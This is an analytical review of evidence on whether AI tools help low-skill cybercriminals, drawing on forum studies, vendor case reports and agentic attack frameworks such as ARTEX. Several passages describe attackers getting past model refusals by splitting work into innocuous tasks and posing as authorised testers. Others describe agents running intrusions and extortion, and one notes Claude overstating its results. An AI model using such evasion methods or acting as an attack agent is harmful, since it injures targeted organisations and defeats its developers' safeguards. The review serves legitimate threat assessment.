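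Other security companies are similarly restrained, even though they stand to gain from alarming customers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that criminals use AI to speed up routine tasks and have not embraced autonomous hacking in the way that was expected. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members asking one another for basic help setting up the tools.

### Why trust and safety staff see barriers falling

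People who protect users of online platforms give a more worrying account. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 experts in Asia, Europe and North America who worked on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The experts described attacks that had become much faster and larger in scale, and said that AI had made it easier for newcomers to produce harmful content such as propaganda and deepfakes. They also expected AI to help defenders, for example by detecting such content automatically.

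This contradicts the forum studies less than it seems to, because the experts were discussing content, not intrusions. A beginner can quickly see whether a fake photograph is convincing but cannot easily tell whether malware will work on someone else's network. AI therefore probably lowers the barrier much more for deception than for breaking into computers. Hughes and colleagues likewise consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. However, the workshops recorded experts' impressions and did not count newcomers.

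### What forum posts miss

Forum studies provide almost no information about state hackers, who have no need to discuss their work in public. They also miss private groups and people who read without posting. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Dupont and colleagues point out that some posters are undercover researchers or police. Criminals may also keep their best methods to themselves.

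Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful technique would sooner or later produce tutorials, services and adverts on the forums, as earlier ones did. This is a good argument about tools that need setup or customer support, but a weaker one about AI agents, because people can get those directly from the companies that make them. For example, when forum members in the study asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, and no underground market developed.

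Forum members may also be using AI less effectively than the best attackers do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that most forum members just typed requests into a model, whereas the attackers in its case reports gave coding agents detailed written instructions for running an operation. This may partly explain why beginners on forums got so little from AI in the same months that agents were completing simulated intrusions in laboratories.

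The other likely reason is that the forum data end on 10 July 2026, so they cannot show how members have since responded to ARTEX and similar frameworks. They also predate the November release of the weights for the model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

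## Case reports of attackers using general-purpose AI

Forum posts seldom show whether an attack worked. Case reports are more informative on this point because they start with an attack that someone has found and investigated. The table sorts the main cases from 2025 to mid-2026 by how skilled the attacker seems to have been without AI, starting with the least skilled. None of these attackers is known to have used a packaged framework such as ARTEX or Cairn, and most used ordinary chatbots or coding agents.

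| Case | Apparent skill | What the person still did | What AI mainly supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer database extortion | Low | Launched the agent; the rest is unknown | Ability |
| Seller of AI-written ransomware | Low | Decided what to build, and marketed it | Ability |
| Firewall campaign | Low to medium | Ran the tools and chose which victims to pursue | Scale, and some ability |
| Rakuten Mobile | Some programming | Bought stolen logins and sold the phone lines | Probably time |
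| Bandai Channel | Years of programming | Found the vulnerability | Time |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Probably experienced | Supplied the methods and directed the attacks | Time |
| State-linked spying | High | Built the harness, chose targets and approved key steps | Time |

"Time" means the attacker could probably have done the work without AI, but more slowly or with more people. These labels are judgements, and the evidence is weakest for the two attackers at the top.

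### Two attackers who seem to have lacked the skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hides malware from antivirus programs. Anthropic's investigators considered the ransomware capable, but thought the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. They gave no figures for buyers or victims.

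The investigators inferred that the British seller lacked skill from what the seller asked Claude to do. That inference could be wrong, because someone who asks a model for everything may be unable to do the work or may just prefer not to. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. If Anthropic is right about the British seller, AI has made it easier to become a supplier, and people who cannot write ransomware can now sell it to buyers who also lack the skill.

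In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed an attack whose operator it named JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that an AI agent entered a server through a known vulnerability in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The agent collected passwords there, then attacked a separate server that held a company's databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

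The agent's behavior is good evidence that a language model was in control. It ran more than 600 different pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose, including which databases were the most valuable to destroy. When a login failed, it worked out the likely cause and sent a corrected program 31 seconds later. A fixed script could not have diagnosed the fault, and a person would have needed longer.

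Much less is known about the person behind the agent. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who objected that many second-hand reports focused on the model and lost sight of the human operator. Walton thought the operator looked like an amateur because they had failed to keep the key and had not given their own bitcoin address. However, Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled the address. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. The lost key is therefore better evidence that the operator was an amateur.

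Clark also did not know which model or harness the operator used, or what instructions the agent had. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. If the operator supplied that password, a person did one of the hardest parts of the attack.

Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could do the same. Such a person could plausibly cause the same destruction, but nothing in the case shows that they could get paid. The security company ZeroFox (2026) considered code written by autonomous agents unreliable and expected it to lead to extortion demands that don't work.

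### The firewall campaign

The best evidence about an attacker's skill comes from a case in which the attacker left working notes on a public server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings often contain passwords for the network behind it. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, without exploiting any vulnerability in the firewalls' software.

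The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to write programs that searched for firewalls, sorted the stolen settings and mapped the networks behind them. The models also produced attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Amazon's investigators said that such a large set of custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team. The attacker copied the complete network password databases of several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting data, but Amazon did not report any encryption.

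AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The notes record repeated failures. When a victim had patched a machine or closed the expected way in, the attacker could not fix the failed exploit or think of another approach, and moved on to an easier victim. These failures are better evidence than a list of chatbot requests because they show what the attacker could not do even with AI.

In the profit formula, AI let this attacker raise n, the number of targets, and lower c, the cost of each, but did little to raise p against a well-defended network. Some of the campaign hardly needed AI, since programs that try common passwords on many machines are old and easy to find. The models probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to sort through hundreds of sets of stolen settings and explore unfamiliar networks.

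The firewall attacker seems to have asked for plans and then carried them out largely by hand, so they were left with unexpected problems they could not solve. JadePuffer's operator left such problems to the agent. For a novice, that may be the most important difference between a chatbot and an agent, although JadePuffer's victim was also poorly protected.

### Japanese teenagers

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers over attacks that involved ChatGPT. The accounts of these cases come from police and the press rather than from companies that sell AI or security, so they are a useful check on the other reports, although they are not court findings.

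In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over an attack on the phone company Rakuten Mobile. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), which cites Japanese media, reported that they had allegedly used ChatGPT to develop a program that broke into the company's network and created fraudulent contracts. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, which cites the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, instead reported that the boys made the program themselves and used ChatGPT to make it faster and more efficient.

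The boys signed up for more than 1,000 phone lines and sold them for an estimated 7.5 million yen, at most about 7,500 yen ($50) a line. They had bought the stolen logins the scheme depended on. Automaton reports around 2 billion logins, many times the population of Japan, so most cannot have belonged to Rakuten Mobile customers. Automaton gives the more specific account of who did what, so ChatGPT more likely saved the boys time than gave them an ability they lacked.

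In November 2025, a boy in his last year of junior high school cancelled 46,812 accounts on the streaming service Bandai Channel, which had to close briefly. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, he had started to learn programming in about the fourth grade and found the vulnerability by analysing the service's data traffic. He then used ChatGPT to write a program to exploit it. Since he could find the flaw, he could very likely have written the program without ChatGPT.

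In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the theft of about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reported that he had made his program with ChatGPT and told investigators it was fun to find vulnerabilities. Florêncio and Herley's theory leaves out attackers like him, since he does not seem to have needed a profit. It is unclear what he could have done without ChatGPT.

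### Experienced attackers

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes one operator who stole data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan thousands of remote-access systems, collect passwords, disguise malware and sort the stolen files. The agent also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to make small victims worth attacking by reading their files. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

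The operator gave the agent written instructions with preferred methods of attack, a system for ranking targets and a false story about authorised security testing. Anthropic did not rate the operator's skill, but the instructions suggest the operator already knew how intrusions work. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, described the benefit as a saving in labour. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which he said one person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

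In other cases, AI also appears to have saved attackers time. A Chinese attacker with broad technical expertise used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. According to research by the security company Sygnia, reported by Axios, a lone hacker used AI to finish a cloud attack in 72 hours, when it would normally take weeks.

When experts attack an unfamiliar system, it is harder to tell whether AI gives them new abilities or only saves them time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic's investigators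 noted that such operators often did not understand the systems they were in and left the details to the agent. An experienced thief may therefore know how to break in and how to sell the data, but still depend on AI for much of the work in between.

Anthropic concluded that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its cases only partly support this, since none of the attackers is clearly a beginner. They include suspected Russian spies and a Chinese group with two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. A lone hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets fits the claim better, but built custom tools with Claude and used a public attack framework.

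### The disputed espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of intrusions.

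The group built a harness that connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by value. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which is a share of the steps in the attack and not a measure of the expertise it needed. In one example, finding a vulnerability and using it to get in took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that people had built the harness and that this was the hardest part. Klein also thought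 the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. AI therefore seems to have let attackers who were already skilled do much more.

A beginner would have had trouble even with the finished harness. Claude's reports often overstated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check the reports.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's machines, that let others look for the same attack. Murray (2025) made the same objection in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these traces privately with companies and research labs. This would help those partners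 but does not let outsiders check the account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's examples partly answer these questions for two sequences of work, but there is no count for the whole campaign. A high rate of requests doesn't show that AI was faster than standard tools, because ordinary scanning programs are fast too.

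TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could. The attackers partly got around refusals by breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing defences. Doubts about reliability are fairer, since AISI's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September, was only 16 minutes. That is consistent with an operation in which people checked the results and the attackers failed to breach most targets. It would be hard to reconcile with an operation that ran reliably by itself, but Anthropic did not claim that.

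Murray also pointed to the low number of successes. A handful out of 30 is hard to judge without knowing how often human teams get into similar targets. For a spy agency, access to one useful government network might justify the whole campaign.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives or its account of who was responsible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested they wanted to be seen. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*,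 an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, attributes the operation to a group with a "likely China nexus".

The lack of evidence is still the strongest criticism. The central claim, that an agent carried out most of the steps, has since become easier to believe, partly because Sysdig captured the code from an attack in which an agent did much the same.

### What case reports leave out

Companies publish the cases they find interesting, and Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. Most of the attackers were therefore using AI to prepare, which readers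 of the dramatic cases would not expect. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. This may mean that AI lets unskilled attackers do things as worrying as skilled ones do. But the score measures how concerning the activity looked to Anthropic, including its potential impact, rather than the damage done. Errors in judging attackers' skill from their activity would also weaken the correlation.

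Some of the companies reporting these attacks sell defenses against them. Sysdig sells software for detecting attacks like JadePuffer's, and Amazon ended its account of the firewall campaign with advice that included its own security products. Anthropic argues that defenders need models like Claude, but its incentives are mixed because it is also admitting that criminals got past its safeguards.

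Secondhand accounts can also exaggerate the original reports. CyberScoop's article began by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches of at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets. Axios, citing Sysdig, listed negotiating with the victim as one of the tasks JadePuffer's operator had automated, but Clark describes only a ransom note with a contact address.

Careless attackers are probably overrepresented in public case reports. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' data unencrypted on an open server. A careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer would leave much less evidence. Public cases may therefore make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

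Novices who fail are even harder to see, because someone who spends a weekend with a coding agent, gets nowhere and gives up will rarely appear in a case report. JadePuffer could be one success among ten attempts by unskilled people or one among ten thousand, and Sysdig's evidence would look the same.

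## Case reports of packaged AI attack frameworks

Most of the attackers described so far had to work out for themselves how to make a chatbot or coding agent useful in an attack. The group behind the disputed espionage campaign of 2025, for example, built its own harness. In July 2026, a finished harness called ARTEX became available as a free download.

ARTEX, a tool from a Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn, automates penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses. On the download page, Autumn said it was for personal learning, research and local tests, and told people not to use it on live systems, according to the Reuters story *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026). Attackers were using it by August. Autumn withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

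### How the frameworks work

A user gives ARTEX a target and describes the goal in ordinary language. Agents then draw up a plan, look for vulnerabilities and run hacking tools against possible ways in. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the agents share what they find and change their approach when something fails, so they can work day and night with little supervision.

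In a hypothetical attack on the dental supplier with forty employees, someone uses such a framework to try to copy its customer list. One agent finds an old ordering page that the staff forgot about years ago. Another tries to get in through that page, fails, and records why. A fixed script for attacking the ordering page would have stopped there, but a third agent reads the record and tries the portal that the supplier's couriers use, which has a weak password.

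A forgotten page and a couriers' portal are realistic targets. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps.

The user has to connect ARTEX to a separate language model, which can be closed, such as Claude or GPT, or open-weight. In the evidence the FBI examined from attackers' own copies, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and price, and to an apparent lack of safeguards against this use.

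CISA names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as similar frameworks that attackers have used. PentAGI and HexStrike are older than ARTEX. PentAGI divides the work among several agents, while HexStrike mainly gives the user's current model access to a large collection of existing security tools. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google found Cairn adept at achieving an attacker's objective when given only the address of a target's machine. The campaigns that investigators have described in most detail involve ARTEX or Cairn.

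### ARTEX and the browser exploit kit

ARTEX and a kit like Blackhole both let people run attacks without knowing how the exploits work. They have little else in common.

| | Browser exploit kit | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $1,500 a year for Blackhole | Free, but the user has to pay for a language model |
| What the user supplies | Visitors to a web page, and malware to install | A target, a goal and access to a model |
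| What it attacks | The visitors' browsers and plug-ins | An organisation's servers, web applications and cloud accounts |
| How it chooses an attack | Matches the visitor's software with a short list of exploits | The model decides, using what the agents have found |
| What happens after a failure | The visitor sees a harmless page | The agents try another way |
| Stages it covers | Getting into one machine | Everything from finding a way in to taking data |
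| How it improves | The seller adds exploits | The user connects a better model |

For a beginner, the most important difference is probably how many stages of an attack each tool covers. An exploit kit gave its customer one infected computer but no help exploring the network around it. ARTEX is meant to continue through the later stages.

How the tools improve matters more in the long run. ARTEX can become more capable without further work from Autumn because models keep improving, whereas Blackhole depended on its author for new exploits. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that open-weight models were approaching the ability of the best closed ones, and that together with tools like ARTEX and Cairn they were "really hitting organizations hard".

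In the profit formula, a free framework reduces the fixed cost F to setup time. The cost per target, c, is mostly the bill for the model, which some attackers have shifted to other people. Sabin reports that Amazon saw attackers use ARTEX to steal logins for AI models and then use the stolen accounts to run further attacks.

ARTEX is free, but a novice who downloads it has to install it, find a model and deal with any faults alone. Blackhole's customers got updates and support from a seller who wanted them to renew. ARTEX's original interface is also in Chinese, although ABC News reports that other developers have released versions in other languages.

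If most of their agents run on models from the same DeepSeek family, ARTEX's users may also interfere with each other, as renters of the same kit did. No investigator has reported how often this happens.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The best-known ARTEX campaign hit South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

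The FBI estimates that the attacker took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reported that attacks had hit seven firms. Reuters counted at least nine targeted banks, though the attacker may not have broken into all of them.

Shinhan Bank said that about 25,000 of its customers were affected. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported far fewer at two other big banks, with 119 customers at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. Well over half of the 67,000 must therefore have come from other firms. Yegaram Savings Bank and BNK Busan Bank were also victims. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which would be useful for telephone scams.

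Investigators know a lot about the attacker's methods because the attacker, like the one in the firewall campaign, left working files in open folders. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified the machines behind the campaign. The folders held ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), ARTEX mainly used a DeepSeek model, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some of the Claude Code sessions. People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its use does not show that Claude carried out the attack. It is unclear which model ran the remaining sessions.

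The security company Zscaler examined two months of the same operator's prompts, from 4 August to 4 October, and IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) summarises the findings. The operator ran ARTEX alongside three other AI tools, using DeepSeek first on a target and then having GLM check DeepSeek's work for gaps. Targets in 19 countries and territories appear in the prompts, so the Korean banks were part of a wider campaign.

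These details suggest that the operator did more than "put in the target." Someone had to decide which tool did what, notice that one model missed things, and bring in a second model to check it. That mostly takes skill at managing AI tools, which a person could acquire without learning how an exploit works.

### The 26-year-old suspect

News reports describe the suspect as a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. This description comes from a Claude Code session in which the user asked for help writing a security researcher's CV and gave an age of 26, a university and a home in Guangdong. Lee reports that the user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19.

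*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not firmly link them. Reuters called a phone number CrowdStrike had published, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. By 8 October, South Korean authorities had not identified or charged anyone, and police were still considering whether a group was responsible.

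The CV is weak evidence of the attacker's ability because it could be genuine, padded or invented. If it is genuine, the attacker had some security training and was not a beginner. If a 19-year-old added seven years to their age to look more employable, the claims about education and experience are less reliable too.

The attacker's questions about money are more informative. The attacker asked where people usually sell data stolen from Korean firms and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade it. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that the attacker had no specific plan to make money. Both findings fit an attacker who wanted to sell the data but had never done it before. The questions also suggest inexperience, because an experienced data thief would hardly need to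 ask where to sell.

The tools seem to have helped this person steal the data but not sell it. We would expect this from Herley's argument about money mules, since the hard part of the crime was now finding a buyer. Nothing in these accounts shows that the attacker was ever paid.

### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise makes software for companies that manage other firms' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, which includes email, file storage and office programs. This requires broad access to each customer's account, and the service has its own credentials, which work much like an employee's password.

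In October 2026, attackers obtained these credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX to try the credentials on one ConnectWise customer after another. The customers had already given the service access, so the group did not have to trick any of their employees.

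The number of organisations that Storm-0940 entered in this attack is unknown. The most quoted figure appears in the FBI's statement that the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one organisation's separate area in Microsoft 365. But Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, reports that the group *attempted* to enter more than 2,250, and that Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts worked. The security company Huntress saw sign-ins at more than 1,000 tenants, of which more than 300 appeared to succeed. Even some of those may not have given the group access, because the ConnectWise application was not always present. Among the tenants Huntress could see, the group probably entered hundreds at most.

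After signing in to some tenants, the agents explored the user directory, changed accounts and administrators' roles, and added credentials that would let the group return, according to Microsoft's finding quoted by Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. These later steps are better evidence of what an AI agent contributes than the sign-ins, since each depends on what the agent finds in that organisation.

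Just before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 spent four days trying passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts. A locked account normally refuses even the right password, so most of these attempts were wasted. A competent person watching the results would have stopped much sooner, so either nobody was monitoring the attempts or nobody minded that they were failing.

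Storm-0940 had been attacking hundreds of other organisations with ARTEX since September. Microsoft likewise reported that most of those attacks failed, but that the group still gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations. In the profit formula, the agents let the group raise n greatly and tolerate a low p.

Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes software for managing Microsoft 365, told Burke that firms could once make mistakes and "still get by on luck". His account of the years before AI roughly matches Florêncio and Herley's theory, but he thinks those years are over. The ConnectWise case only partly supports his view, because attackers reached the customers through a shared supplier, and many may have had no weakness of their own.

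### Other campaigns, and what the numbers count

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another espionage group, which combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Sabin reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations worldwide in 11 days in October. By comparison, the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported had about 30 targets in all.

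Palo Alto Networks found that Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September.

The headline figures of the four campaigns measure quite different things:

| Campaign | Framework | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | ARTEX | About 67,000 | People whose data the attacker took |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | ARTEX | More than 2,250 | Customers that the group tried to enter |
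| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | More than 200 in 11 days | Organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking attackers | Cairn | 25, against at least 19 organisations | Operations |

Only the Korean figure counts people who suffered a known loss. The other figures are good evidence that attackers can now target many organisations at once, but weak evidence of how often they succeed. Calculating a success rate requires reliable counts of both the organisations attacked and those broken into, and none of these campaigns has both.

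Other reports give little detail but show how widely the frameworks have spread. Google described an intrusion in the US aerospace sector that used Cairn. Two technology companies, Railway and Chainstack, reported attacks involving ARTEX in November. CISA has responded to incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Many US departments disclosed breaches that autumn, but AI frameworks may not have been behind all of them.

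### Do they serve people with "minimal technical expertise"?

The FBI claims that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, likewise said that people could now hack with AI "even without specialized skills". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that would-be hackers used to lack the ability, but "now you only need the intent to be successful".

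If this is right, some of the known users should be beginners. The table shows what investigators have reported about the known users, and the last column gives judgements inferred from those reports.

| User | Framework | What is known | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator behind the Korean bank attacks | ARTEX, with other AI tools | Made one model check another, left files exposed, asked where to sell data | Unclear; perhaps some training |
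| Storm-0940 | ARTEX | State-aligned data thieves, active since 2021 | Probably high |
| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | Spies who attack high-value targets | Probably high |
| Attackers seen by Palo Alto Networks | Cairn | Spoke Chinese and ran 25 operations in about two months | Unknown |
| Attackers on universities in Asia | Cairn | Reportedly found a zero-day with Cairn's help | Unknown |
| Thieves of AI accounts, seen by Amazon | ARTEX | Used stolen accounts to power more attacks | Unknown |

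None of them is clearly a beginner. Greig reports that Microsoft has also seen other prominent Chinese state groups using ARTEX. The two campaigns that the FBI singles out illustrate its claim poorly, since a state-aligned group with five years' experience carried out one and the person behind the other may have worked in security.

The list is skewed towards established groups, however, because security companies follow them for years and recognise them by their habits. A beginner with no track record would appear in these reports as an unknown attacker or not at all. The attackers in three of the six entries are unknown, and CISA has not said who was behind its "numerous" incidents. The lack of a confirmed novice after about four months of attacks is therefore only mild evidence against the FBI's position.

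The Korean operator is still the best candidate for a non-expert attacker. They seem to have been new to selling stolen data and careless about security, but they also kept several AI tools running for two months. Valadon's joke about the grandmother omits the work of installing such tools, and requests for help on forums suggest that many people could not keep them running alone.

CISA's finding that the frameworks don't change which techniques attackers use or which vulnerabilities they target is compatible with the FBI's account. The techniques have been public for years, but beginners couldn't use them without learning when and how each one applies. A framework that supplies this knowledge could help a beginner greatly without adding any new techniques. The FBI's list of how ARTEX got in supports CISA's finding, since it includes weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code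 of web pages, and services that required no login.

CISA's finding means that ARTEX lets a beginner attempt only what a competent attacker could already do. "We know how to defend against this stuff," Meyers told ABC News. An organisation that has dealt with the familiar weaknesses is in a much better position than one that hasn't.

The limit may not last. Amazon says attackers used Cairn to discover an apparent zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities, Greig reports. That would be an exception to CISA's rule. More exceptions are likely as attackers connect stronger models to the same frameworks, since the best models can now find zero-days in laboratory tests.

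People also still choose the targets, and that choice can matter more than the rest of the attack. Storm-0940 picked a supplier whose credentials were accepted by thousands of other organisations. A novice who used the same copy of ARTEX against small firms one at a time would have gained far less for the same effort. The FBI warns that agents can map which organisations trust one another and so find suppliers worth attacking. An agent might then suggest the target, but a person would still need to know what to ask for and what to do with the result.

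The claim that attackers need minimal expertise is plausible for getting into a poorly protected organisation, although no published case proves it. The claim is much weaker for carrying out a whole profitable crime, because the one attacker who looked inexperienced got the data but then had to ask a chatbot where to sell it.

### Speed and noise

In several of Storm-0940's attacks, less than three hours passed between the first move against an organisation and privileged access to its cloud systems. Canadian officials reported the same speed in incidents they had handled, according to Greig. The FBI gives the same figure but apparently took it from Microsoft, so it is probably not a third independent finding. These were the fast cases, and neither Microsoft, the Canadian officials nor the FBI has published a typical time.

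A three-hour intrusion is more likely than a longer one to finish before staff can notice it. Suppose a firm's staff work from nine to five on weekdays and an intrusion begins at a random moment. If it lasts three hours, the chance that it starts and finishes while nobody is at work is about two in three. If it lasts 48 hours, the chance is only about one in ten. An attacker can improve these odds by starting on a Friday evening, since AI agents can run through the weekend.

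An attack that is easy to notice can still succeed, because an alarm only helps if a person or a program acts on it before the attacker has finished. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as "forensically noisy", meaning that it leaves plenty of traces and may set off alarms. Storm-0940's password guessing produced more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told Sabin that thieves may only need to take something valuable before defenders stop them, and that state hackers could disrupt important systems in that time.

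Noise does hinder attackers. The FBI reports that security software on victims' machines blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. This fits Irregular's laboratory results, in which evasion was a weak point.

It is less clear how much of the speed comes from AI. Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute is about 48 a second, which an ordinary script can manage. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found that the traces of the ConnectWise attack were consistent with Microsoft's account, and attributed them to scripted tools that an operator was steering.

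AI probably saves more time between steps, when a person would otherwise have to read the last result and decide what to try next. JadePuffer's agent, for example, recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds. AI also shortens preparation. CyberInsider reports a case described by Google in which a criminal used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. Because one person no longer has to direct each step, the same operator can run many intrusions at once.

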